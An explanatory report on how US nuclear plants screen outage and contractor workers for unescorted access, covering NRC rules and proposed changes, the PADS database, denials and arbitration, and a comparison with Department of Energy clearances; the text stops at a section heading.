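The NRC has temporarily stopped citing plants for some failures in one part of the screening, the identity check. Its investigators examined several possible violations and concluded that the agency needed to clarify what plants must do. The agency's own inspection procedure was also too vague. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 73.56 Requirements*, tells NRC staff that until June 30, 2027, they should not cite licensees for certain failures to verify identity. The memorandum is the fifth revision of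 a February 2020 memorandum. Contractors can't use the federal immigration database that is open to licensees, but they can do the same validation through E-Verify, the government's website for checking new employees. Licensees must still make sure that a contractor has validated a worker's identity before they grant access. But a plant that neglects this duty may face no citation, so it has less reason to look closely at what its contractors do.

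### Longer gaps between audits

The June 2026 proposal would extend the audit interval for contractors and vendors from 12 to 24 months, and for licensees' own programs from 24 to 36. Licensees would have to keep access records for three years instead of five. The NRC expects the changes to reduce costs and paperwork. It argues that security would not suffer, because licensees would still review their programs periodically and the agency would still inspect them.

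The NRC would keep the audit interval shorter for contractors than for licensees because contractors work outside a licensee's routine processes, where the licensee can't easily observe them. This is a good reason, but the proposal would relax audits more for contractors, the group that the NRC considers harder to observe. The contractor interval would double, while the licensee interval would grow by half. Contractors now have audits twice as often as licensees, and under the proposal they would have them one and a half times as often.

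Plants refuel mainly in spring and fall, so a contractor could screen crews for four outage seasons between scheduled audits instead of two. Falsified screening could go unnoticed for longer, and more plants could rely on it in the meantime. A licensee could still audit more often, and a careful one probably would after changing contractors or finding an error. The NRC's explanation gives no figures on what the yearly audits have found. If they rarely find anything serious, the longer interval may be reasonable, but the NRC should publish the evidence.

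### Speed and conflicts of interest

The main advantage of delegation is that screening can start early. A contractor knows whom it plans to send before the plant does, and it can collect forms and contact employers while the plant prepares for the outage. Once a licensee has authorized a worker, an approved contractor can also keep that authorization current between jobs, so the next plant has much less to do.

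Large contractors can also afford specialists. In *Helping Access Authorization personnel do their best work better*, Day & Zimmermann, a company that screens nuclear workers, advertises trained investigators, electronic history forms and live tracking of each application. The company says it handles more than 10,000 investigations a year. A plant that needs a thousand extra workers twice in three years would struggle to justify a permanent department of that kind.

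The same volume makes the work hard to supervise. Auditors can check only a small share of 10,000 files. They can see that a file contains two references, but not whether anyone spoke to those references. The reviewing official can judge a bad reference only if the contractor reports it. If the contractor leaves it out, the file looks the same as an honest file for a good worker.

Hiring a separate screening company helps somewhat, because that company doesn't profit directly from placing each welder on the crew. But the contractor chooses the company and can replace it if too many applications come back late or with problems. The licensee also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the outage to start on time, and its reviewing official may be reluctant to question the work of a contractor supplying half the crew.

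The licensee has more to lose than the contractor if an insider gets through, which is a good reason to leave the decision with it, but it needs to see enough of the evidence to decide well. The licensee in the 1991 case was right to ask for complete investigations instead of conclusions. Auditors at the time also had success telephoning applicants' former employers and references to ask whether the contractor's account was true. A plant could do this for a random sample of files before each outage, without telling the contractor which ones. A few dozen calls would take a small team a day or two and could expose an invented reference before the worker entered the plant, whereas an annual audit might find it months after he had left.

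## How are short-term workers cleared in time for an outage?

Plants clear returning workers quickly by repeating only part of the screening. How much they repeat depends on how long ago the worker last had access, at that plant or another, and whether that access ended favorably, usually because the job was done. A welder who left another plant three weeks ago can enter after some paperwork and an identity check. If she has been away four months, she can start work while the plant is still calling her former employers. If she has been away more than a year, the plant must finish its checks before she starts, as it must for a newcomer.

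### How long the worker has been away

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the period runs from the day after access ended to the day the worker applies again. The tests in the last column come from Part 26, and NEI's guideline combines them with the other checks.

| Time since access ended | Background checks | Can the worker enter before they are complete? | Drug and alcohol tests |
|---|---|---|---|
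| Up to 30 days | Consent, personal history form, identity | No | None after 5 days or fewer; random selection after 6 to 30 days |
| 31 to 365 days | The same, plus the main employer in each month since access ended | Yes, during the employment check | Negative alcohol test and a drug sample before entry; the drug result can come later |
| More than 365 days, under 3 years | Consent, history form, identity, credit, references, criminal record, psychological assessment; every employer in the past year and the main employer in each earlier month since access ended | No | Negative results from both before entry |
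| 3 years or more, or no earlier access | Full first-time screening, with three years of employment history | No | Negative results from both before entry |

The regulation is less clear than the table about absences of 31 to 365 days. Plants must meet the ordinary requirements "with consideration of" the interval, and the text that follows covers only employment history. NEI's list for these absences has no credit report, references or FBI check, but the regulation doesn't expressly waive them. For absences of up to 30 days, three checks are explicitly enough, under a passage the NRC added in 2009 to correct an error in its draft.

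The names of the intervals are also confusing. In 73.56, a return after 31 to 365 days is an "update" and a return after more than a year is a "reinstatement". Part 26 and NEI's guideline reverse the two terms. The NRC says the June 2026 proposal would swap the headings in 73.56 without changing the checks. For now, a screener who reads "reinstatement" in one document and looks it up in another could skip a psychological assessment.

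### One welder, three returns

Suppose a welder's access ends favorably on March 20, 2026, and she applies to a second plant on April 10. Under the regulation, that counts as 20 days away. She has to sign a new consent form, fill out a new history form and prove her identity, but nobody has to call the firm she worked for in between.

The second plant also enters her in a one-time draw for a drug and alcohol test. NEI sets the odds of selection at no less than the normal random testing rate for a 30-day period. That is about 4 percent at the present annual rate of 50 percent, so she will probably start without a test. She would not be entered in the draw if her employer had kept her in an approved program of random testing and behavioral observation since March.

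Her access ends again on May 5, and she applies to a third plant on September 14, after 131 days without access. This time the plant needs a negative alcohol test and a drug sample before she enters. It must also evaluate what she discloses about arrests and any drug or alcohol problems. If nothing in her answers raises a concern, it can restore her access and then contact her main employer for each month since May. Under NEI's guideline, it also verifies any period of unemployment of 30 days or more.

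She leaves in late October and does other work for 20 months. When she applies again in June 2028, the plant must contact every employer from the past year and the main employer in each of the eight months before that. She needs a new psychological assessment, a credit report, two references and an FBI check, and she can't enter until the reviewing official has evaluated the results. If she stayed away until November 2029, the plant would have to treat her as a newcomer.

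None of these shortcuts would apply if the first plant had ended her access unfavorably in March. She would need the full first-time screening, and no plant could let her in, even with an escort, until she passed it. Plants rely on shared records to learn of such cases. A welder who still holds access at one plant needs only an identity check and the right consent to get access at another, and can hold access at several plants at once.

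### Starting before the calls are finished

The plant has five business days after restoring access to finish the employment check. If it restores the welder's access on Monday, September 21, its deadline is Monday, September 28. It can take another five business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of no potentially disqualifying information about her from the past five years. If the check is still unfinished on October 5, the plant must withdraw her access until it is done.

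NEI's guideline is looser about the extension. It prohibits an extension only if the plant knows of drug or alcohol information from the past five years that no licensee has reviewed. A recent theft conviction would prevent an extension under the regulation's wording but not, by itself, under the guideline's. The regulation should prevail, since a guideline can't waive it.

The drug test has a similar grace period. If the laboratory hasn't reported within five business days of the sample, the plant must withdraw access until the result arrives. Many plants once preferred to run initial urine tests on site because a quick negative result helped them process outage workers on time. According to the NRC, certified outside laboratories have since become much faster, and no plant now runs these tests on site. The June 2026 proposal would remove the option to do so.

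A withdrawal for lateness doesn't count as a refusal. NEI's guideline requires the plant to record it where other licensees can see it, but prohibits the plant from mentioning it to anyone making a background inquiry. Once the missing answer arrives and is favorable, the plant must remove anything linking the worker to the withdrawal from her personnel record. This is fair because the delay is often the fault of a former employer or a laboratory, although the worker still loses the shifts.

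In the two weeks before the plant found out, a worker who concealed a July firing could work through nearly half of an average fall 2026 outage, or almost all of the shortest one.

The grace period for employment checks applies only to people who need to enter the plant. If a vendor's engineer needs unescorted access authorization but not access itself, the licensee must finish the employment check and the drug screening before recertifying the authorization. A welder can therefore enter the protected area before her checks are finished, while an engineer who stays in an office has to wait. The engineer may well be able to do more damage, which is a reason to make both of them wait, not just the engineer.

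### The end of temporary access for newcomers

Plants could once give newcomers temporary access while parts of their first background investigation were unfinished. The current rule doesn't allow this, because the reviewing official must have all the required information before granting first-time access.

The change was part of the tightening of security after September 11, 2001, the details of which the NRC still protects. The likely reason is that temporary access let people the plant barely knew move as freely as people it had fully screened. Anything investigators found in the third week would have come too late to stop an attacker who needed only a few days inside. In the 1991 case, the contractor certified an employee before a damaging reply arrived, which shows how easily an unfinished check can miss a crucial fact.

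Returning workers pose less risk. A worker who comes back within a year has already passed a full screening, spent time under observation, and drawn no complaint from her last plant, so the unfinished check covers at most a year.

### When access lapses

If someone spends more than 30 continuous days outside a qualifying access authorization program, the licensee must terminate that person's access or authorization. To regain it, the person must go through the checks for returning workers.

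Approved contractors keep authorizations current between jobs by continuing behavioral observation of their workers. Under such a program, NEI's guideline lets a worker's completed checks remain valid indefinitely, subject to periodic rechecks. A contractor's permanent welder can therefore move from plant to plant all year with very little new screening, while a welder hired separately for each outage starts a new interval every time. This difference is reasonable if the contractor actually sees its permanent welder between jobs. If that welder spends six weeks at home waiting for the next outage, he is observed little more closely than the welder hired for each outage.

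The way the regulation counts days can also understate how long a worker has been away. The interval starts when the plant ends the worker's access, even if the worker left the program earlier. On a literal reading, a plant could leave a departed worker's access open for 30 days, and the worker could then apply elsewhere within another 30 and face only the lightest checks, even though nobody in the industry might have seen them for two months. The interval ends on the day of the application, so a worker who applies on day 28 and starts on day 40 still qualifies for the lightest checks.

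### Vital areas

Unescorted access lets a worker inside the fence, but to enter a vital area she must also be on that area's list, which managers reapprove at least every 31 days. Planned outages last about that long on average, so a manager might reapprove an outage crew's names once, or not at all, before the crew leaves. The first approval therefore matters most. A manager can list a welder only for the room where she has a job, or for every room her crew might need. Listing her for every room avoids having to update the lists when the schedule changes, but gives her more places to do harm. Under the June 2026 proposal, qualifying plants could reapprove their lists every six months instead, which is longer than any outage on the fall schedule.

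Plants can also limit what one person can do in a vital area. The proposed text includes a two-person rule for times when there is a credible threat to the site. Nobody could then be in a vital area alone, and the two people would have to stay in each other's sight. This would help protect against a worker whom the screening misjudged, but it would require more staff.

### Escorts instead of screening

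A plant can admit people without screening them if an escort watches them. In its 2006 draft rule, the NRC proposed a maximum of ten visitors per escort in the protected area and five in vital areas. It dropped these limits from the final rule because it thought the ratio should depend on the site and the reason for the visit. The limits remain in its guidance, and each plant must state its own ratios in its security plan.

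At those ratios, escorting the 1,400 temporary workers at the Columbia plant's 2021 outage would have taken at least 140 of its roughly 1,000 permanent staff, or 280 if all the work had been in vital areas. Over a 36-day outage, 140 escorts would work about 5,000 shifts. The real number would be higher because outage workers don't move in groups of ten, and a welder and an inspector in different rooms each need an escort. Escorting makes more sense for a specialist who comes for two days to repair one pump.

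Escorts also don't fully replace screening. The NRC requires them to have training, a way to call security promptly, and a general knowledge of what their visitors are allowed to do. An escort with only general knowledge would notice a visitor wandering off, but might not notice one tightening the wrong valve. One commenter on the draft objected that a plant could assign blind or deaf escorts. The NRC replied that escorts must be capable of the job, but it declined to set minimum physical standards for them, as it had never had any.

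Another commenter wanted plants to keep out anyone about whom they had derogatory information, even with an escort. The NRC refused because plants would then have to investigate every visitor to avoid being penalized, which would defeat the purpose of escorting. The NRC does bar people who have an access-denied status at another plant. An escorted visitor may therefore be someone the plant would have rejected as a worker, as long as no plant has actually rejected them.

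Commenters also asked for short-term "escorted digital access", which would presumably have let an unscreened specialist work on a plant's systems while someone watched. The NRC answered that 73.56 covers only unescorted access and that its cybersecurity rule covers digital systems. The access rule therefore has no escorted option for people who work remotely.

The June 2026 proposal would extend escorting to people who build new reactors. Workers who construct safety or security equipment must currently belong to a fitness for duty program. The NRC would let companies escort them instead, as it allowed at Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia under a 2019 exemption. The escorts would have to belong to a full fitness for duty program and directly observe the workers. The NRC expects this to help with workers who are on site only briefly.

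This would not affect outage workers at operating plants, who would still need screening to enter unescorted. The case for it is stronger at a construction site, where there is no fueled reactor to sabotage. But an impaired welder can leave a bad weld that is still there when the reactor is running, and an escort who isn't a welder may not recognize it, so inspection of the finished work would have to catch it.

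### What the shortcuts can miss

The lighter checks rest on the sensible assumption that someone several plants have found reliable is unlikely to become dangerous in three weeks. They also mean that plants don't have to clear a worker who takes four outage jobs a year from scratch each time.

The main weakness is that some gaps never get checked. In the example, nobody had to call whoever employed the welder between March 20 and April 10. The September check goes back only to May 5, and the 2028 check only to October 2026. If a firm fired her in early April for threatening a foreman, and she left the job off her form, no later employment check would reach it unless she stayed away from nuclear work for three years, and by then the job would probably be too old for the three-year history. A traveling worker with many short gaps could accumulate several such jobs.

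The psychological assessment has the same problem. A worker outside the critical jobs needs a new one only after more than 365 days without access, so a welder who works at least one outage a year could take it only once in her career. Many permanent employees could too, but they have supervisors who know them. The proposal to end repeat credit checks would make this worse, because under NEI's guideline a welder who always came back within a year would never need a second credit report.

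A worker who is arrested during a gap of a few months and hides it may also go unnoticed, since NEI lists no FBI check for a gap of that length. The next periodic check could be years away. An arrest-notification service such as Rap Back would help only if somebody kept the worker enrolled between jobs.

The shortcuts mostly increase the risk from people with a problem on record, such as a firing, an arrest or a debt, that one more inquiry would have found. They make little difference for an insider whom a hostile group recruits between outages, because that person may have a clean record, good references and a steady job, and would probably pass a full screening too.

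Plants could reduce that risk without much extra work. They know their outage dates months ahead, and contractors know many of the people they will send, so most of the calls to employers could be made before the crew arrives. A plant could then use the grace period only for late replacements, and keep those workers out of vital areas until the last employer has answered.

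## What does the industry's shared database record, and what follows from an entry?

Before a plant admits a welder who has worked elsewhere in the industry, it can look her up in the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), the industry's shared database. Her entry shows whether she has held access at other plants and how that access ended. If it ended favorably, the plant can reuse much of the earlier screening. A denial or an unfavorable ending restricts her at every plant.

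### From a pilot project to every plant

The Nuclear Employee Data System (NEDS), a pilot that a group of utilities funded in the 1980s, was meant to standardize the minimum information that each utility would accept from the others when a worker arrived, and the information it would supply when the worker left. According to *The nuclear employee data system*, the data fell into six areas: personal, security, health physics (protection from radiation), respiratory protection, medical and training. A 1985 paper, *The Nuclear Employee Data System (NEDS)*, lists access to security-related information about individuals among the system's most important features. The utilities evidently wanted to check workers' security information as well as their training.

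PADS is probably the successor to NEDS. Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a news brief from the company that then administered the database, traces PADS to a group of utilities that wanted to staff their plants faster in the early 1980s. The brief doesn't mention NEDS, but the date and purpose match. The participants agreed on rules in 1988, and PADS was running by 1989. NEI, the industry's trade association, took over oversight in 1994, and the whole industry has used PADS since 1999. By the end of 2010, it held records on more than 400,000 workers, and only a handful of Areva employees worked on it.

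### Who controls access to PADS

NEI oversees PADS, and licensees join by signing a participation agreement. The agreement also commits them to follow NEI's screening guideline, so each plant knows what another plant's "complete" background check included. A 2014 workshop notice in the NRC's public files lists a PADS system administrator under NEI's name, along with a system operator and site administrators. An NEI task force with members from the plants' operating companies advises on the guideline.

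In early 2018, NEI cut off access to PADS for NextEra, one of the largest operators, which owned plants in Florida, Iowa, Wisconsin and New Hampshire. NextEra had canceled its NEI membership after disagreeing with the association's support for a federal plan to subsidize struggling coal and nuclear plants. Its subsidiary Florida Power & Light sued on February 2, five days before an outage at its St. Lucie plant, where the workforce can more than double during a shutdown. Courthouse News' *Nuclear Plant Loses Access to Background Check Database* reports that the company argued a 1995 agreement entitled it to use PADS without being a member. The company also said it had paid its share of the costs and that NEI was demanding another $860,000. NEI's chief executive replied that NextEra had lost access by canceling its membership, and called the lawsuit's allegations "counter-factual".

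The outage went ahead on time because the company had made contingency plans. NEI also kept supplying the data that NextEra needed to comply with federal regulations. The regulation requires plants to share information but doesn't name PADS, so a plant can comply without it. According to the lawsuit, though, screening without PADS takes longer and costs more, and the plants that remain in PADS have to do more by hand because the database is incomplete. Each plant benefits when the others take part, which is a good reason not to make participation depend on membership in a trade association that also lobbies.

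### What an entry contains

According to Areva, PADS records radiation doses, access data, fitness for duty information, and training and skills. The doses matter because a traveling worker is exposed at several plants, and no single plant would otherwise have the total. Training records can save a returning worker from repeating a course.

The access data include "background check confirmations", which suggests that staff at another plant can see that a check was completed, but not necessarily everything the investigators found. Courthouse News describes the contents more broadly, as information on workers' criminal histories, psychological evaluations and drug test results. The difference matters for privacy because a line confirming that a welder passed her psychological assessment reveals much less about her than the psychologist's report would.

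Some entries are sensitive even if they contain only a status. NEI's guideline has separate provisions for sharing information about people who withdrew a request for access, withdrew their consent, were denied access, or are in a drug or alcohol follow-up or treatment program. A worker recovering from alcoholism can therefore expect the next plant to know about the treatment. The plant needs this information to continue any follow-up testing, but most employers never see this sort of medical detail.

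The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants, contractors and vendors to keep personal information from unauthorized people and to store it securely. They need the worker's signed consent to disclose it to anyone outside a short list, which includes the NRC, police with a court order, people deciding an appeal, and representatives who need the information for their duties, such as reviewing officials and auditors. Contracts with screening companies must also require confidentiality.

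### The duty to share

A plant can deny access to someone solely for refusing to sign the consent form that authorizes this sharing, so someone who objects to the database has little choice but to look for work outside the industry.

Once a worker has signed a release, other licensees and contractors must give a plant the information it requests about an earlier denial or unfavorable termination. Ordinary former employers can refuse to answer a plant's questions. So if a plant sees another plant's denial in PADS, it can find out the reason for it.

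Plants have more freedom with favorable information. A plant may rely on checks another plant or contractor has completed, provided it makes sure the other program kept those checks up to the regulation's requirements. But it isn't required to rely on them, and it can refuse a worker no matter how many other plants have accepted that person.

Plants must also keep the shared data current. If a plant or contractor learns something new, it must correct or add to the data and make sure other licensees receive it. If the information could count against a worker, whoever discovers it must, that same day, tell the reviewing official at every plant where the worker currently holds access or authorization.

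Suppose a pipefitter has access at two plants and has applied to a third. On Tuesday, the first plant discovers that he hid a conviction for theft. It must tell the second plant's reviewing official that day. It must also update the shared data, but the same-day deadline doesn't cover the third plant, where he is only an applicant. That plant could miss the news if it looked him up on Monday and decided on Wednesday. Checking PADS again just before the decision would prevent this.

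The second plant's official must evaluate the information and take appropriate action, which may mean ending the pipefitter's access. The regulation sets no deadline for this, but when workers report their own arrests, the official must evaluate the circumstances on the day they report them. It would make sense to apply the same deadline to information from another plant, since a worker who hid something is at least as worrying as one who reported it.

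If the usual system fails, plants must pass the information on manually as soon as reasonably possible. The NRC can inspect the records in any shared database.

The same-day deadline applies only to information that counts against a worker. If a plant discovers that it confused the pipefitter with another man of the same name, it must correct the data, but the regulation sets no deadline for doing so. The stricter rule for warnings is understandable, because a dangerous worker can do harm within hours. But an innocent worker can lose an outage job within days, and a plant can send a correction as fast as a warning.

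### What a denial does at other plants

One plant's decision to deny a person access restricts every other plant. Under paragraph (h)(3) of the rule, anyone whom another licensee has identified as having an "access-denied" status must pass the full first-time screening before any plant may let them into a protected or vital area. The same applies to anyone whose last access ended other than favorably. NEI defines access-denied as the status of a person whom a reviewing official, after evaluating potentially disqualifying information, doesn't consider trustworthy and reliable.

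A worker who has been denied access may not enter even with an escort, although plants may escort visitors about whom they know almost nothing. A reviewing official has already found a reason to distrust the denied worker, while the plant has no particular reason to distrust such a visitor.

The prohibition also covers electronic access, so someone with a denial can't take actions by computer that could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency response, even under supervision. This means a vendor can't get around a denial by having an engineer do this work remotely while a colleague supervises.

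Paragraph (h)(3) is probably broader than the NRC intended. If a plant suspends a worker's access because a credit check is late, that worker's status is also "other than favorably terminated". Read literally, the paragraph would keep the worker out of every plant until they completed a full first-time screening, even though another paragraph forbids plants to record such a suspension as a denial. The NRC could fix this by naming the statuses it means.

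A denial alone doesn't permanently exclude anyone, though some violations of the drug and alcohol rules do. The NRC tells workers they can still apply to other plants. A second plant may complete the full screening, look into the reasons for the denial and decide that the person is trustworthy. But it has little incentive to do this for an outage worker, because the full screening takes longer than the checks for a returning worker, and another worker with a clean record may be available for the same five-week outage.

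The effect can also last a long time. Plants must keep access records, including the evidence behind a denial, for at least five years. The regulation gives no period for the shared data, and by default, plants must keep records until the NRC terminates their license. If that default applies to the shared data, an entry could outlast the evidence behind it. A worker who applied again after eight years might then have a denial in PADS that nobody could fully explain or check.

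The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would increase this risk by cutting the minimum retention period from five years to three. It would not change the effect of a denial, the appeal procedure, the privacy requirements or the same-day notice. The NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) has since moved the deadline for public comments past July 27. If the NRC shortens the retention period, it should also require plants to remove a denial from the shared data once they have discarded the evidence for it.

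### What workers can do about an entry

After a denial or an unfavorable termination, workers can do more than review and correct their information. They can also ask in writing for everything the plant holds on the decision, and the plant must provide it promptly. The plant may remove private details about other people, including a source's name. This protects a coworker who reported a threat, but it also makes a false report harder to answer, since the accused worker may not know who made it or why.

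Independent managers then conduct an internal review. The regulation sets no deadline for it, so an outage worker could win a review after six weeks and find that the outage had already ended.

These managers also work for the company that made the decision. They can be independent of the reviewing official and still share the company's interest in avoiding risk. If they wrongly uphold a denial, they mainly harm the worker, whereas the company would be held responsible for letting a saboteur back in. The NRC considers complaints about the procedure but doesn't routinely judge the decision itself. The Department of Energy, by comparison, offers its contractors' employees a hearing.

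Workers have better protection against entries caused by a delay. If a plant suspends a worker's access because a check is late, it must erase the suspension once the check comes back clean, as it does for returning workers. It also must not record a suspension as a denial if the cause is an evaluation that the plant started and the worker can't control.

The NRC tells workers that information about a denial stays on file for five years, even if a plant restores their access. This makes sense if the plant changed its mind about a real conviction, but it is much harder to defend if the conviction belonged to somebody else.

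### Arbitration and the Exelon case

Some union members can take a denial of access to an arbitrator, a private individual chosen jointly by the union and the employer. When the NRC published its original access rule in 1991, it said it had never meant plants to abandon the review procedures in their union contracts. It also took the position that a person wrongly denied access could sue in state or federal court, according to an amendment to the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012).

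The 2009 version of the rule left it unclear whether arbitrators could restore access. It required "an impartial and independent internal management review", which some plant owners took to mean that nobody outside the company could overturn a denial. Exelon, which ran plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, read it that way. It had fired two employees, one for failing a drug and alcohol test and lying about substance abuse, and the other for lying about alcohol abuse. It also revoked their access because the lies showed that they were untrustworthy. Both cases were headed to arbitration when Exelon asked a federal court to declare that an arbitrator couldn't restore access.

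Exelon won in the district court. Local 15 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which represented 1,600 of the company's workers, appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit reversed the decision in March 2012. It found the new wording ambiguous but didn't believe the NRC would "flip-flop" on a long-standing and controversial policy without announcing it, according to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012).

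The ruling mattered because a fired worker needs both the job and access to the plant to return to work. *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012), an article in the union's newspaper, *The Electrical Worker*, describes members who had won grievances over their firing but still couldn't return because the company wouldn't let them into the plant. If Exelon had won the appeal, an employer could have refused access to any worker who won such a grievance and so prevented their return.

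In *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, Judge Posner (2012) agreed that the court had applied the law correctly but called the result "disturbing". He objected that no public body would review either a company's decision to revoke access or an arbitrator's decision to restore it. He worried that arbitrators tend to split the difference because both sides have to accept them for future cases. In a firing case, this often means reinstating the worker without back pay and with a last warning. That compromise may be sensible for lateness, but it doesn't suit decisions about access, because a worker is either trustworthy enough to enter a plant alone or not.

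Posner wanted the NRC or Congress to create a government review that both employers and workers could use. Alternatively, he suggested, the NRC could forbid arbitrators from restoring access unless the worker was right on every point.

The NRC's staff did propose a new rule in 2015, to make clear that only licensees could make the final decision. The Commission told them to develop it through the normal process and to include a "robust" appeal procedure for workers. The staff then asked the union and Exelon about actual cases. The results are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019):

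| IBEW members, over 32 years | Number |
|---|---|
| Lost their access and their jobs | 371 |
| Took the case to arbitration | 46 |
| Returned to work | 14 |

So about one in eight went to arbitration, and about 30 percent of those returned. None of the 14 had harmed safety or security. Exelon reported four cases in which arbitrators reversed its decisions, and the NRC knew of no problems with the workers who got their access back. The staff concluded that arbitration posed a potential but not significant risk, and estimated that a new rule would cost a net $4.5 million. The NRC dropped the project in August 2019.

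These numbers show that reversals are rare, but not that the workers who returned were safe. If each of the 14 had a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious problem, there would still be a 23 percent chance that none did. The union's data were incomplete and left out other unions. The 30 percent figure also doesn't measure how often plants are wrong, because workers with strong cases are more likely to go to arbitration and arbitrators may compromise.

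Commissioner Jeff Baran had voted against the rulemaking in 2016 because the NRC had always allowed outside reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019). Commissioner Kristine Svinicki suggested that the agency's yearly threat review might routinely cover the subject.

In one of Exelon's four cases, an arbitrator's ruling led the company to remove disqualifying information about a worker from the shared database. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that this broke its rules, which require a licensee to keep such information there, and issued a "noncited violation", a finding without a formal citation. The worker never returned to the plant. An arbitrator may therefore be able to restore a person's access at one plant but not clear the record visible to every other plant.

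Employers have continued to contest arbitration. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a worker reported that he faced a drunk-driving charge, as the rule required. NextEra revoked his access, fired him and refused to arbitrate, arguing that the dispute was really about access. The Seventh Circuit sided with the union, according to BNSK Law Blog's *Revocation of Required Security Clearance Does Not Change Nature of Discharge Dispute*. The case also shows that workers can lose their jobs after reporting themselves.

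All of this helps outage workers less than it helps permanent employees, because the contracts in these cases were between plant owners and their own employees' unions, and outage workers usually work for contractors. Employees at plants without a union have only the internal review. Workers can still sue, but few would sue a utility over a five-week job.

### Is PADS a blacklist?

A list of rejected workers that every employer in an industry must consult resembles a blacklist. Posner came close to this criticism when he warned that losing access may bar a person from "his chosen line of work". A welder who is denied access can still work in other industries, but a reactor operator has few other places to use that training.

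Unlike people on a secret blacklist, workers know about PADS, have the right to learn why a plant refused them, and can apply elsewhere. Most entries presumably help the people they describe, because a good record saves them from repeating the full screening at each plant. The utilities' original purpose was to avoid that repetition.

The security argument for sharing denials is also strong. If plants didn't share them, a person rejected by one plant for making threats could keep applying until another plant missed the evidence. The plants with the weakest screening would attract the applicants the others had turned away. The NRC likewise cites the risk to the public in defending the strictness of its rules.

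The criticism is stronger when plants apply different standards. A plant may be stricter than the NRC requires, and a denial under that policy has the same effect elsewhere as a denial for planning sabotage. A worker whom most plants would have accepted can therefore need a full screening everywhere because they applied to the strictest plant first. The agenda for NEI's 2014 workshop included "An Adjudication Matrix Proposal", presumably a common table for deciding similar cases the same way. Such a table would make denials more consistent but leave officials less room to consider a person's circumstances.

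The industry is right to share denials, but a denial that affects a worker at every plant in the country should get more than a review by the company that issued it. Posner's government review would be fairer if its deadline were short enough to help someone with a five-week job. As a smaller first step, the NRC could require plants to correct a mistaken entry on the day they discover the mistake.

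## How does the Department of Energy clear its contractors' employees?

Federal agencies investigate the Department of Energy's contractor employees, and only federal officials may clear them. The employer makes some checks of its own and explains why the person needs a clearance, but it has no say in the result. At a nuclear plant, private companies do most of the screening and make the decision.

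The department owns the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and the plants that build them. Companies, universities and nonprofit groups operate 16 of its 17 national laboratories under contract, and contractors also run the weapons plants. Most of the people it clears therefore work for contractors. The Department of Energy's current order, *Personnel Security* (2022), last changed in October 2024, puts them through the same process as federal staff and gives their employers extra duties.

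These orders bind a company through its contract. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the orders that apply to it in an appendix to its prime contract. On August 18, 2026, it added a new security order that the department had approved 13 days earlier. The prime contractor must pass the requirements on to its subcontractors. A company that breaks the rules on classified information or weapons material can face a civil penalty.

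### What the company does first

A company needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company itself is fit for such work, before its staff can work with classified information or weapons material. The new order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), also requires the company to have a facility security officer and a favorable finding on foreign ownership, control or influence. It applies the same conditions to contracts involving other hazardous material that a saboteur could use, or department property of significant value. The NRC's access rule has no equivalent. It requires a licensee to audit a maintenance contractor's screening, but not to ask who owns the contractor.

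The company then checks the person it wants to clear. Since the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulation* (2009), the security clause in these contracts has required background checks and a drug test for applicants and employees who don't yet have a clearance. The 2009 clause called for checks of education, credit, references, the past three years' employers and, where the law allowed, local police records. If the company finds something damaging, it has to consider whether the person is still suitable for the job. In its response to comments, the Department of Energy recorded one national laboratory's complaint that the clause referred both to the government's clearance criteria and to the company's own personnel policies.

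These checks resemble the ones a contractor makes for a nuclear plant, but they matter less because federal investigators will look into the applicant's past themselves, even if a weapons laboratory invents a reference. A plant may never find out that its contractor has invented one.

Next, the company has to justify the request. Suppose a subcontractor wants to put a software engineer on a project at a weapons laboratory. The laboratory's main contractor reviews the request and sends it to the Department of Energy's personnel security office. The request must describe the engineer's duties, the classified information she will use and how often she will need it. The department gives "A security clearance is required to perform contractual duties" as an example of an unacceptable justification.

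A company may not request a clearance to avoid having to escort someone, to prepare for classified work it might win later, or to build up a pool of cleared employees. It also may not treat a job applicant's existing clearance as the deciding factor in hiring. These limits reduce the number of people who can see secrets, and they spare others an intrusive investigation. They would be a poor fit for outage work, because plants rely on contractors who keep a pool of screened welders ready for the next job.

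### What Q and L open

The department's two access authorizations, Q and L, allow access to Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material. They also allow access to special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The department sorts this material into categories, and Category I poses the greatest risk because it includes the quantities most useful for a bomb.

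| | Q | L |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Up to Top Secret | Confidential only |
| Other national security information | Up to Top Secret | Up to Secret |
| Special nuclear material | Category I, and smaller amounts that a thief could realistically combine into it | Categories II and III, unless a site's own assessment requires otherwise |
| Background investigation | Same level as a Top Secret clearance | Same level as a Secret clearance |

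The investigation for a Q normally includes interviews with the applicant and with people who know them, while the one for an L relies more on records. National standards set the content of both, so the department can't shorten either investigation when a project is running late.

A clearance only makes a person eligible for access. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. A Q holder who works on one weapon component may not read about another out of curiosity. The vital-area list at a nuclear plant similarly limits access to people who need it for their work.

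Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance. In rare cases, the department grants a "limited access authorization" to a foreign citizen with urgently needed skills that no eligible US citizen can supply. This authorization doesn't cover Restricted Data, Top Secret information or special nuclear material, so it can't replace a Q or L clearance. Nuclear plants have no citizenship requirement.

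### The investigation and the decision

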